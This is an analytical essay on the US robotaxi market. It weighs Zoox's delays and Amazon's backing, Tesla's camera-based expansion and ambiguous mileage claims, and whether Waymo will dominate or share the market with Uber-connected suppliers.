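When Brooks gave his reasons at the start of 2026, he placed Zoox about two years behind Waymo and doubted that it had the capital to grow as quickly as Waymo or Cruise. He ranked it second because its own vehicles were carrying passengers on public streets with nobody else on board.

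According to Axios, Zoox designs and manufactures its own vehicle, runs the depots and controls nearly every part of the ride. Its co-founder and chief technology officer, Jesse Levinson, argues that this allows Zoox to do things other companies can't. The doors open only on the safer side of the street. Cameras inside check whether the cabin is clean before the next pickup, and the system alerts riders who leave a phone or a coffee behind. Someone waiting in a crowd can choose the lights and sounds that identify their vehicle. These features are pleasant, but they aren't reasons to expect Zoox to win. The commercial argument is that a company with no partners to pay keeps more of the fare. However, Zoox also has more to get right, and manufacturing is the hardest part to learn quickly. Tesla has also chosen an integrated design, but it started with almost two decades of experience building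 cars.

The missing steering wheel has already delayed Zoox. A vehicle without the controls that federal standards assume needs an exemption, and Fortune (2025) noted that Zoox's approach had let some competitors get onto the streets faster. When Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, rides were free, and the company had just stopped committing to charge for them by the end of that year. Three months later, it planned to start charging in Las Vegas in early 2026 and in the San Francisco Bay Area after that (Gerut, 2025, *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026*). Federal permission came only at the end of July 2026. The Uber launch slipped as well. In March 2026, Zoox and Uber announced it for the summer.

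| Step | Zoox's plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rides in Las Vegas | End of 2025, then early 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
| Paid rides in the Bay Area | After Las Vegas, in 2026 | Still free in December 2026, with a waiting list |
| Rides through Uber in Las Vegas | Summer 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Rides through Uber in Los Angeles | By mid-2027 | Not yet due; the plan is now simply "2027" |

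Delays of a few months are common in this industry, and regulators caused part of these. Still, Brooks credited Waymo with keeping its promises, and Zoox has not earned that.

The paid service is conventional. Zoox calculates the fare from a base rate, the distance and the time, and shows riders the full amount before they book, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026). The Next Web's *Zoox will start charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* reports that prices match the "comfort" tier of ordinary ride-hailing apps, plus a fee for airport trips. The airport rides run between Harry Reid International Airport and the Strip, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026). This route gives Zoox access to some of the steadiest taxi demand in the city.

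Zoox is further from being a business outside Las Vegas. Before it began charging, it also carried passengers for free in San Francisco, Austin and Miami as part of its testing, according to Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). The San Francisco service started in November 2025, when members of its early-rider programme, Zoox Explorers, could travel between any two points in most of SoMa, the Mission and the Design District. A year later the zone covers much of the city, but Maxwell reports that people who want a ride in the new neighbourhoods must still join a waiting list, and Zoox has given no date for opening the service to everyone.

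Zoox's lag behind Waymo is clearest in Los Angeles. According to Hall, Waymo began public service there in October 2023, won approval for paid driverless rides in March 2024 and opened to anyone in its service area that November. Zoox started in Santa Monica in November 2026, with a public waiting list to follow in 2027. On that schedule, Zoox is at least three years behind in the city.

The partnership with Uber is Zoox's first with an outside ride-hailing app. It gives Zoox access to many more customers, but Zoox still doesn't control its own demand. Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026) explains that Uber customers can't pick a Zoox. They may get one when they order any of five ordinary ride types, and turning on a preference for autonomous rides improves their chances. The ride costs nothing extra, and the service covers the Strip, downtown and the Arts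 District, according to Kommersant's *Uber запустил поездки на роботакси Amazon без руля и педалей* (2026). Zoox still takes bookings through its own app and does its own maintenance. Uber and Zoox also have a separate deal with MGM Resorts, whose Las Vegas properties are so large that finding the car is a problem. The three companies will work on pickup points and signs.

Zoox sells rides only in Las Vegas, where the market is already crowded. Waymo started charging there in September, a month after Zoox. Motional's driverless cars arrived on the Uber app just over two weeks after Zoox's did. Uber doesn't promise Zoox or Motional a particular share of its customers.

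Zoox reported a total of nearly one million riders in early August and roughly one million in December, so it's hard to tell how much the paid launch has added. The December figure may be out of date. If it isn't, four months of fares, airport trips and Uber bookings have raised the total very little.

### What Amazon's backing is worth

Amazon could pay for Zoox without much trouble. Levinson told Axios that scaling the technology will take "double-digit billions" and that Amazon understood, when it bought the company, that the project would need more time and money than Zoox projected. The low end of that range, $10 billion, is a little more than one month of Amazon's operating income, which was $28.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Spread over five years, it would be $2 billion a year, less than 1% of the $220 billion that Amazon expects to spend on capital projects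 in 2026.

Amazon's willingness to keep funding Zoox is harder to judge. Most of the $220 billion is for AI data centres, and Amazon's free cash flow over the previous twelve months was minus $42.4 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its shares fell 7% on the evening of the results. A loss-making taxi service is an obvious place for a company under that pressure to look for savings, however small. Alphabet has similar worries, having spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in a single quarter, but Brooks thinks Waymo could probably raise large sums without its parent, given a valuation he put at around $100 billion. Nothing suggests that Zoox, which charges for rides in only one city, could do the same.

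Levinson says that Amazon loves Zoox's purpose-built vehicle and would not have bought the company without it. Amazon did not respond when Axios asked about his remarks. It has long described Zoox as a long-term investment, which is encouraging but not a commitment. Delivering parcels would be the obvious link to Amazon's main business, but Levinson has ruled that out for now. He told Fortune in December 2025 that Zoox had a "laser focus" on moving people.

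Amazon's wealth gives Zoox time, but Amazon could still stop funding it, as General Motors did with Cruise after spending at least $10 billion. Amazon can absorb such a loss more easily, and it has never had to defend a crash like Cruise's. But General Motors also owned a working service in San Francisco and had said for years that it believed in it.

### How much hangs on second place

Zoox can decide the fate of driverless taxis only if every other operator fails, because one success is enough to keep the industry alive. Suppose Waymo has a one-in-five chance of failing. If all the other companies were certain to fail with it, the industry's fate would depend on Zoox in that fifth of cases. If there were an even chance that at least one of Tesla, Motional and the rest would survive Waymo's collapse, the figure would fall to one in ten. These numbers are invented, but they show that the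 disagreement is over the other companies' chances, which Brooks in effect treats as zero. That was a reasonable guess in March 2025, when Tesla had not yet carried a passenger, but it's a poor one now.

Zoox would also have to be large enough to carry on alone, and it isn't yet. The federal exemption allows up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. To reach that number, Zoox would have to build about 200 a month, nearly twice as many as it has built in total so far. Its factory in Hayward, California, can reportedly make 10,000 a year, and Zoox has leased two more buildings nearby. In June it unveiled the version meant for volume production, due later in 2026, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Unveils Its Production-Intent Robotaxi, Arrives Later This Year* (2026). The plan is therefore physically plausible, but 5,000 vehicles would put Zoox only a little above Waymo's present fleet, which Waymo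 plans to multiply by five.

Even then Zoox would have less freedom than its rivals. The exemption bars its vehicles from driving on roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour or in heavy rain or snow, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon's Zoox starts charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Those limits matter little on the Strip, but they would greatly restrict a company that had to replace Waymo in Los Angeles or Denver.

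Zoox may still influence the market more than its fleet size suggests. It was the first company in the country to charge for rides in a vehicle with no driver controls, and a carmaker with a similar design can now cite a federal decision in Zoox's favour. Zoox is also testing whether passengers prefer a cabin designed for them to an adapted car, which neither Waymo nor Motional is doing.

Amazon is most likely to close Zoox in the situation General Motors faced, where the leader is growing quickly and catching up looks too expensive. In that case Waymo has succeeded, riders have plenty of robotaxis to choose from, and losing Zoox hardly matters to the industry. Zoox would matter a great deal if Waymo collapsed, but Amazon would then have to keep spending billions on a business in which Alphabet had just failed. Brooks can be right about Zoox only if Amazon is willing to do that and Tesla,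 with far more cars on the road, is not.

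## The case that Tesla will overtake them

Tesla's supporters expect it to overtake both Waymo and Zoox. In *The Race between Waymo, Cybercab, and Uber*, Pueyo quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who describes the market as a race between Waymo cutting its hardware costs and Tesla getting its system to drive well enough. Waymo's cars already drive themselves but cost a lot, while Tesla builds cheaper cars by the million. On this view, Tesla will add cars faster than any rival can once its software is good enough.

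### Cameras, data and a factory

Pueyo gives the fullest version of the argument, and he discloses that he bought Tesla stock while writing it. He argues that eight cameras on all sides of a car capture more than a pair of human eyes, so if people still drive better, it must be because they process what they see better. AI keeps getting better at processing, so he concludes that cameras will be enough, even in bad weather. Leaving out lidar makes each car cheaper. Tesla also uses much lighter maps than Waymo does, according to analysts at the investment bank CICC cited in 刘 (2026), *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*. Musk has called the result "a general solution that works anywhere", in contrast to Waymo's city-by-city approach, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026).

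Tesla also has data from its customers' driving. They had driven six billion miles with the supervised version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) by October 2025, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary* of that quarter's earnings call. A year later, 1.74 million customers had active subscriptions, up 67%, according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. Their cars encounter rare situations every day, and each time a driver takes over, Tesla can learn where the software went wrong.

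Tesla's six billion supervised miles are about 30 times what Waymo had driven by August 2026, and no competitor has a comparable total. But those miles have helped Tesla less than its supporters expected, and Waymo still took the human out of the car years earlier. One likely reason is that once a driver corrects the car, the trip gives little information about what the car would have done next.

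Tesla could build a fleet the size of Waymo's in twelve days if its Cybercab line ran at full installed capacity. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) puts that capacity at more than 125,000 cars a year, or about one every four minutes around the clock, but notes that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate. In March 2025, Musk told staff that the line would ultimately finish a car in less than five seconds. That would be more than six million cars a year, roughly fifty times the installed capacity.

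Pueyo thinks the Cybercab will be cheap as well. Tesla has removed the steering wheel, pedals, back seats, rear doors and rear window, so the car has about 60% fewer parts than a Model 3. He infers that it will cost less than a Model 3, which sells for $30,000 to $40,000. He puts a Waymo at around $70,000 now that the company is moving from Jaguars to Hyundais, down from perhaps $150,000. These are outside estimates, and the cost gap they imply has narrowed.

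The last and boldest part of Tesla's plan is to let customers add their own cars to the taxi fleet when they aren't using them. This would bring in cars that Tesla has already sold and no longer has to pay for. In October 2025, Musk told investors that there were millions of cars on the road that "with a software update become full self-driving cars", according to a transcript from AlphaStreet. The scheme hasn't started. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October 2026 Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year. The skipped question was about upgrades for cars with Tesla's older computer, Hardware 3. Tesla has given those cars a cut-down version of its newer software, which suggests that they may never be able to run the full version. Fewer cars can therefore join by software update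 alone than Musk implied, perhaps millions fewer.

On the July 2026 earnings call, Tesla's executives said, as their supporters do, that reliability was the key to expansion. They also said they expected demand to far exceed supply, so they had no plans for now to offer rides through other companies' apps, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

Two Chinese competitors whom 刘 interviewed disagree about how much operations matter. Zhou Guang, who runs the self-driving company DeepRoute, puts the quality of the driving model first and operations second. Wang Haojun, the finance chief of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, says that charging, insurance, parking, ground crews and remote staff make up a large share of the cost, so a company that cuts only the price of the car gains little. Tesla's case is stronger if Zhou is right.

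### From safety monitors to Cybercabs

Tesla's service provided no evidence for or against the main claim in its first seven months, because every car had an employee in it. By October 2025, its cars in Austin had driven more than 250,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat but a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area had driven more than a million miles with a human driver. At that time, Musk expected to remove the employees from cars in large parts of Austin by the end of the year.

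Tesla began offering the public rides without a monitor in Austin in January 2026. A month later, *Waymo's Expansion Is Leaving Tesla In The Dust* (Levin, 2026) reported 44 active Teslas in Austin, including those with monitors, compared with around 3,000 Waymos nationwide. In April, Tesla launched unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). Reuters reporters who tried the service there in the following weeks found long waits and sometimes no cars.

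By the end of May, Tesla had opened the whole Austin area to unsupervised rides, with about 20 cars to serve it. 刘 places all 20 in Austin, so Dallas and Houston can have had very few. Tesla could have built 20 cars in minutes, but Musk said he was waiting for the next major version of the software, V15, before expanding. This is evidence for the view of Tesla's supporters that software was the bottleneck, but it also means that Tesla's manufacturing advantage had not helped it for a year.

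Tesla launched its robotaxi service in a small section of Miami in early July (Chen, 2026, *Tesla expands robotaxi service to small section of Miami*). It added Tampa and Orlando on 21 July. By 20 August, the Austin fleet appeared to be running without any staff on board (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

Tesla put its first Cybercabs into public service in Austin on 3 September, after a summer of road tests and rides for employees on its factory campus. Texas listed 420 Tesla vehicles at the time, 45 of them Cybercabs (TechRadar, *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*). Cybercabs reached Dallas on 19 November, and a teaser from Tesla's robotaxi account pointed to Miami on 10 December, which would be their first city outside Texas (Schock, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab*). Tesla has also extended its Austin zone to the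 northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park, and Musk has said that a Model Y without a steering wheel or pedals will follow.

Tesla's July update lists six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida as "Ramping Unsupervised" but the Bay Area as "Safety Driver". 刘 reported in June that Tesla had withdrawn 158 cars from the Bay Area, but the update still counts the service there as live, so the withdrawal was probably partial or brief.

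### How many cars run with nobody on board

Tesla doesn't say how many of its cars carry no staff, and the crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 cars in early December doesn't separate them. A reasonable minimum is the 518 Cybercabs that riders had recorded by 26 November, since nobody can drive a Cybercab and a monitor would take up one of its two seats. The maximum is about 1,150, assuming that the Bay Area still had 158 cars with drivers and that all the other cars ran without staff. The true figure is probably in the upper half of that range, because Tesla seems to have dropped its monitors in Austin in August and had moved to driverless service around the clock in Dallas by November.

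The miles say more about how busy the cars are, but Tesla has changed what it counts several times.

| Date | Miles to date | What the figure covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 250,000 | Austin, nobody in the driver's seat, monitor aboard | VectorShift |
| October 2025 | 1 million | Bay Area, human driver | VectorShift |
| July 2026 | 2.5 million | All paid miles, with or without staff | The Standard |
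| July 2026 | 380,000 | Paid miles with no monitor | The Standard |
| Early September 2026 | 1 million | Unsupervised | TechRadar |
| End of September 2026 | Nearly 2 million | Driverless | 苏 |
| 18 October 2026 | 3.1 million | Tesla's safety report; Texas, Florida and California | DoNews |
| 2 December 2026 | 10 million | "Autonomous", with no definition | Kothari |

The October figure of 3.1 million miles appears to be almost entirely driverless, even though it includes California. Tesla had already driven about 2.1 million paid miles with staff aboard by July, and nearly two million without staff by the end of September. Those add up to more than four million, so the October figure can't include both.

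The ten million figure is harder to interpret. It implies 150,000 miles a day since 18 October, which is implausible for driverless cars alone. If the total also includes the 2.1 million supervised miles, the driverless part is at most 7.9 million, and the daily average falls to about 107,000. That is around 90 miles a day for each of 1,150 cars, about half what a Waymo drives in California. This is more plausible for a fleet whose cars arrived gradually.

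At Waymo's ratio of miles to rides, this lower mileage cuts the estimate of Tesla's driverless rides from 130,000 a week to about 95,000, or a sixth of Waymo's total in September. The estimate could easily be off by a third in either direction, since typical trips are longer in Houston than in San Francisco and nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles its cars drive without passengers.

### Objections, and how Tesla answers them

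Investors raised most of the objections in July, when the objections were strongest. Forrester analyst Paul Miller compared Tesla's 380,000 unsupervised miles with more than 200 million for Waymo. Barclays analysts wrote that Tesla's supposed advantage was its ability to scale quickly, yet many investors saw the rollout as slow. Colin Langan of Wells Fargo asked why the fleet was still "in the dozens as opposed to hundreds".

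Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, replied that a few cars can cover a lot of miles and that growth was "literally exponential", but so early in the curve that other people had trouble seeing it. His forecast turned out to be good, though it sounded like an excuse at the time. Tesla's unsupervised cars drove about 15,000 miles a day between that call and early September, 36,000 a day for the rest of September, and 61,000 a day in the first half of October. Daily mileage grew nearly 20% a week, doubling about every four weeks. The fleet also grew, with Texas listing 42 Teslas at the end of May and probably around 1,840 six months later.

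The objection about coverage is also weaker than it was. In July, Tesla's zones in Houston, Miami, Tampa and Orlando were mostly quieter neighbourhoods away from the centre. Vaibhav Taneja, the finance chief, said the company wanted to fix software and operational problems in a small fleet before deploying at high volume. Waymo did the same, and it's a sensible way to run a taxi company, but it implies that Tesla's system does not simply work anywhere. Lars Moravy, who heads vehicle engineering, instead said Tesla was going city by city because each city has its own regulations. That explains little about Texas and Florida, where Tesla faced few restrictions and still started with a handful of cars.

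Tesla's dependence on those two states is now the more serious problem. Kothari notes that the vast majority of its robotaxis operate there because other states make it harder to deploy them. California, where Waymo gives more than half its rides, has no driverless Teslas. On the July call, Tesla said that federal regulators support self-driving cars, that state and city rules vary widely, and that it will persuade officials with the cars' performance on the road. It also opposes rules that prescribe a technical solution in advance. This approach may work, but it would take time even if the cars perform well. Tesla says preparations are under way in Arizona and Nevada, but those markets are much smaller than California.

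Tesla has given no good answer to the complaint about its milestones. It can separate supervised miles from unsupervised ones, as it did when it used the word "unsupervised" for its July and September milestones. Dropping the word in December makes the new figure look like a larger count of the same kind of miles. If Tesla had driven ten million unsupervised miles, it would have had every reason to say so.

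### Comparing growth fairly

Kothari observes that Tesla's initial growth appears much faster than Waymo's, which took ten years to reach ten million miles and one more year to reach twenty. Tesla took less than a year and a half. This comparison favors Tesla because Waymo's first decade included most of its research, while Tesla's time is counted only from when it began carrying passengers. The count excludes the years Tesla spent developing the software in its customers' cars.

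If Tesla's one million miles were all unsupervised and its ten million three months later include both supervised and unsupervised miles, the two figures don't show a tenfold rise. On the lower reading, Tesla's unsupervised total rose at most nearly eightfold.

Tesla may already be adding rides faster than Waymo in absolute terms, not only in percentages. Waymo went from 400,000 rides a week at the end of 2025 to about 570,000 in September, a gain of about 19,000 weekly rides each month. Tesla's driverless cars probably went from about 13,000 rides a week in August to 95,000 in November, a gain of more than 25,000 weekly rides each month. Both gains are estimates, and the comparison includes a bad period for Waymo, which kept its cars off freeways for part of the summer. According to Levin, Waymo was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of 2026. It will probably miss that target by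 a wide margin.

If Tesla kept growing by 13% to 20% a week, it would match Waymo's autumn mileage between January and March 2027. Growth that fast rarely lasts long. Waymo's rides doubled during 2025 and have grown more slowly since. To drive 650,000 miles a day, Tesla would need about 3,800 cars that each drive as many miles as Waymo's do, most of them in Texas and Florida, and enough passengers there to fill them.

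Tesla's supporters have always been right that it can build cars on a scale neither Waymo nor Zoox can match, so vehicle supply is not the obstacle to overtaking them. Tesla added about 1,060 Cybercabs to the Texas list between early September and late November, an annual rate of less than 4% of the production line's capacity. Tesla says a shortage of battery packs is the main limit on how many vehicles it can build, and it has to divide its output between customers and its own fleet. But a few thousand taxis would be a small share of output for a company that delivered 486,532 vehicles in the third quarter.

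### What remains of Brooks's dismissal

Two of Brooks's reasons for leaving Tesla out no longer hold, because driverless Teslas now operate in Texas and Florida, and many of the Texas cars have no steering wheel. Tesla also has the money he thought a competitor would need. It held $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, although its quarterly profit had fallen 43% from a year earlier to $787 million.

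His distrust of the company's promises is still justified, because the company has so far only promised the customer fleet. His rule about who is on board also still applies, and it excludes the Bay Area service and an unknown part of the ten million miles.

His main test was how often a human has to help, and Tesla has offered no evidence on this that an outsider could check. Tesla reports its milestones in miles, which don't show how often remote staff step in. If its software needs far more help than Waymo's, Tesla can still afford to put thousands of cars on the road, but each new car would add to its wage bill, and the growth of the past four months would become expensive to continue.

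## One dominant operator or many: Waymo alone against the Uber and Lyft networks

Brooks and Tesla's supporters disagree about who will win, but both picture a race between companies that each run their own cars. Another forecast is that Waymo is already so far ahead that it will take most of the market by itself. A third is that many suppliers will offer driving software, and Uber and Lyft, which already have the passengers, will sell rides from all of them through their apps.

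### Why Waymo may not need a rival

Waymo's software seems to work in new places without much rebuilding. The company opened in four new cities in September 2026. Lambert reported that in October it added nearly 250 square miles to its zones in five cities within a week. It couldn't have done that if it had to re-engineer its system for every district. But Waymo already carried passengers in all five cities, so the October expansion is better evidence that it can widen a zone quickly than that it can enter a new city quickly.

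According to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), it also raised $16 billion in February at a valuation of $126 billion, after a year in which it gave 15 million rides, more than triple the year before. The outside firms Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia led the round, but Alphabet was to contribute $13 billion of it, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). If so, outsiders supplied less than a fifth, and the round doesn't test Brooks's view that Waymo could manage without Alphabet's money.

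The $5 billion loan that followed in October, Waymo's first debt, is a better test. Octus' *Waymo seeking up to $3B from private lenders to fuel growth* describes early talks over $2 billion to $3 billion, and cites a source who expected even that to rank among the largest financings on record for a company with negative operating earnings. Lenders wanted to lend more than Waymo first sought. *Complement our equity financing with debt* (Dina, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they charge 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate. That margin alone comes to about $260 million a year, nearly as much as the $284 million that the research firm Sacra estimates for Waymo's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. Still, lenders get their money back before shareholders do, so they need only believe that somebody would pay more than $5 billion for Waymo, not that it is worth $126 billion.

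Waymo reportedly wants to spend the loan on cars. DiMauro reported that it plans to grow from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027. Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026) adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Both targets come from unnamed people familiar with the plan.

Waymo will almost certainly miss the first target. Sacra counted about 4,000 vehicles on 4 November, which left eight weeks to add another 4,000, or about 70 a day. Waymo had 2,500 cars late in 2025, according to The Economist's *The trillion-dollar robotaxi race*, so it had been adding about 140 a month, or 5 a day. The recent jump in Waymo's Texas registrations is the only sign that a large batch may be close to service.

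The 2027 target is less far-fetched, although it requires about 1,100 cars a month from October 2026, eight times the recent rate. Hyundai says it will make "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo, and the Ojai, a van from Geely's Zeekr brand, is already in service in three cities, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Asplund, in *Booking.com of robotaxi*, puts the cost of a robotaxi at $50,000 to $175,000, so 16,000 more would cost between $0.8 billion and $2.8 billion, which the loan covers. Waymo will find it harder to secure depots, staff and passengers.

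Twenty thousand vehicles is also roughly the number an operator might need to break even on its operations. *Here at Last*, by Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (2026), estimates the threshold at 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles in 10 to 15 cities. It found that operators typically add only 250 to 300 cars a year in each city. At that rate Waymo, which now serves about 15 cities, would add at most 4,500 a year.

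### Slower growth in California

Waymo wants five times as many cars in 14 months. The main reason to doubt that plan is that its California ridership has grown more slowly than its fleet in 2026. Rides there averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, by Hubbard's calculation. September's record was only 8% above the previous peak, in April. If rides kept growing 8% every five months, they would take nearly four years to double.

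That comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because its cars stayed off the freeways for more than two months of that period. Hubbard had said in advance that a recovery in both the number of trips and their average length would show that the freeway pause explained the slump. Both recovered, and the average trip rose from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third, even though freeway access returned only partway through that quarter.

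The freeways don't explain the whole slump. Waymo's fleet kept growing through it, and the distance its cars drove without an assigned ride rose 50% in one quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that cars may have been preparing new territory, or that the partial return of freeways may have left cars poorly distributed. If the fleet mostly outgrew demand, expanding it to 20,000 cars would require finding most of the riders in places where Waymo has barely started. Those include much of California, where Waymo won permission in August for a far larger territory than it serves.

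Waymo may not expand as fast as its targets imply. In February it said it was laying the groundwork for rides in more than 20 additional cities in 2026, including Tokyo and London. By October it had opened in about nine, all in the US, and was still testing in Tokyo and London. Even so, it expanded far faster than any rival.

### What Uber and Lyft offer instead

Uber tried to build its own self-driving cars but sold the project to Aurora in 2020. It now wants people to book other companies' self-driving cars through its app. Asplund compares this to Booking.com, which takes a commission on hotel rooms without owning the hotels. He divides the market into companies that run everything themselves (Waymo, Tesla, Zoox), companies that license driving software, apps that supply passengers, and firms that finance and maintain the cars. An app does best if the software becomes cheap and interchangeable,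 because then no supplier can demand a large share of the fare.

Uber has been adding autonomous vehicle suppliers. It had 20 autonomous partners worldwide in mid-2025, according to Uber (2025), and Asplund counts more than 25 about a year later. Uber also has many more customers than Waymo. The Economist cites estimates of 45 million monthly users for Uber and one million for Waymo in late 2025.

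What matters for the American market is how many of these partners can carry passengers with nobody else in the car.

| Company | Where riders book | Nobody on board today? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Mostly its own app; Uber in Austin and Atlanta; Lyft in Nashville | Yes |
| Zoox | Its own app; Uber in Las Vegas | Yes |
| Motional | Uber in Las Vegas | Yes, since 2 December 2026, with a handful of cars |
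| Nuro, with Lucid cars | Uber in the Bay Area, from early 2027 | In tests only; no public riders |
| Avride | Uber in Dallas | Unconfirmed |
| May Mobility | Uber in Arlington; Lyft in Atlanta | Unconfirmed |
| Tesla | Its own app only | Yes in Texas and Florida; no in California |

Motional's launch made Las Vegas the first American city where Uber's customers can get driverless cars from two suppliers, according to Modern Robotics' *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026). Riders order an ordinary Uber, may get a Motional car at no extra cost, and can switch to a human driver. The cars don't go to the airport yet, and only a handful were available at launch, according to Dnistran's *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*. Motional nearly collapsed in 2024, and it took four years to get from its first Las Vegas pilot with Uber, in 2022, to driverless service.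 Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, expects Motional to catch up with the leaders in two years, according to Nam's *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* (2026).

Hyundai stands to gain if either Motional or Waymo succeeds, because it is the majority owner of Motional and is also promising Waymo tens of thousands of cars. Motional and Waymo both use the Ioniq 5, so the vehicle doesn't set them apart.

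Nuro, which makes driving software, is a step behind Motional. It began tests with an empty driver's seat on 24 November in Lucid Gravity cars. Employees will ride first, and the public will follow in the first quarter of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). Faisal's *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (2026) lists the test area as Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, and notes that Nuro is one of only six companies with a Californian permit to test without a driver. Before the driverless tests began, Nuro had tested the cars around the clock for nearly a year with an operator at the wheel.

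It is still unclear whether Avride and May Mobility carry public passengers without an employee aboard. Uber's list of partners also includes Baidu and WeRide, Chinese companies whose public driverless services are outside the US, and Wayve, a British software company with no fleet of its own.

Uber said in November 2025 that it expected autonomous cars on its network in at least 10 cities worldwide by the end of 2026, and named Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area among those to come in 2026 or 2027, according to TheFly's *Uber sees AV deployments in at least 10 cities*. It has since announced driverless launches in both places for 2027. Austin, Atlanta and Las Vegas are the only US cities where Uber's customers can definitely get a car with nobody else aboard.

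Most of those cars are Waymos, because Zoox's fleet is small and Motional's is tiny. For now, then, the theory that Waymo will become one supplier among many depends on Waymo's own cars. Asplund calls the alliance between Waymo and Uber uneasy, which makes sense because Waymo gives up part of each fare to reach Uber's customers in two cities, and Uber gets its best product from a company that sells rides directly to customers almost everywhere else.

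Uber is also becoming less like Booking.com. It has agreed with Lucid and Nuro to put 20,000 robotaxis on the road over six years, the same number Waymo wants by the end of 2027. Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)* reports that Uber's finance chief told investors in late 2025 that the company would "lean in with our balance sheet early on". Financing its suppliers' cars exposes Uber to some of the risk it was supposed to avoid as an app.

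### High fixed costs, but room for several companies

Economists expect a few companies to dominate an industry when it costs a lot to get started and little to serve one more customer. Driving software fits that description. According to Hagenmaier and colleagues, some companies have spent more than $10 billion on research before launching, while entering a new American city costs $15 million to $30 million. On those figures, entering all 15 of Waymo's cities would have cost at most $450 million, less than a twentieth of the $10 billion.

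If a company spreads $10 billion of research over ten years, the research costs $250,000 per car per year with 4,000 cars, more than the car costs. That falls to $50,000 with 20,000 cars and $10,000 with 100,000. This is the strongest economic argument for Waymo dominating alone, because a company a fifth of its size has to recover five times as much per car for the same research, or write the research off.

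The argument has limits because the market may become very large. Hagenmaier and colleagues expect about 350,000 robotaxis in the United States by 2035. If a company needs 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles to break even on operations, that market has room for 17 to 23 companies of the minimum size. There won't be that many, since the break-even point excludes the cost of the original research, but the cost of running a fleet doesn't by itself rule out a fourth or fifth operator.

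Latecomers may also spend less on research. Asplund thinks the newer companies, which train one large network and test it in simulation, can build a driving system with a third to a fifth of the capital the first generation needed. This is still a forecast, because none of the companies he has in mind runs a driverless taxi service in the United States.

### How more cars shorten the wait

The other force towards concentration is local. With more idle cars in a zone, one is likely to be nearer when somebody asks for a ride. Shorter waits attract riders, whose fares pay for more cars.

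A small calculation shows the size of the effect. If idle cars sit at random points with a density of *d* per square mile, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one is 1/(2√*d*) miles. In a zone of 50 square miles, about the size of Waymo's in Houston in September, 25 idle cars give a *d* of 0.5, so the nearest car is on average 0.71 miles away in a straight line. If the route by road is 30% longer and the car averages 15 miles an hour, it drives 0.92 miles and arrives in 3.7 minutes.

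| Idle cars | Idle cars per square mile | Pickup time at random points | Pickup time if doubling halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 3.7 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| 50 | 1 | 2.6 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| 100 | 2 | 1.8 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| 200 | 4 | 1.3 minutes | 0.5 minutes |

By geometry alone, doubling the number of idle cars cuts the pickup time by 29%. The last column uses a stronger effect from *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium* (Rosaia, 2024), which found that doubling the density of idle human drivers in New York halved the wait, after adjusting for traffic speed and neighbourhood. Under either rule, the gain shrinks with each doubling. The first saves at least a minute and the third about half a minute, which few riders would notice. A rival can compete with Waymo in a given city with a smaller fleet, as long as it has enough cars that riders don't give up waiting.

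A rider's wait depends on how many idle cars are nearby, so total fleet size can mislead. The Economist says Waymo's policy is to put relatively few cars in each of several markets, which keeps them busy but makes waits longer. Waymo's 4,000 cars average about two per square mile across all its zones. With 20,000 cars in the same zones, the average would be about eleven, and the distance to the nearest idle car would fall by more than half if the share of idle cars stayed the same. The improvement will be smaller because Waymo will use many of the new cars to open new areas.

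### What happens when riders keep two apps

If two companies split 100 idle cars in that zone, one with 80 and the other with 20, the geometric rule gives a wait of 2.1 minutes for the larger company's riders and 4.1 minutes for the smaller's. People who use only one app will tend to choose the larger company, which can then afford more cars, widening the gap.

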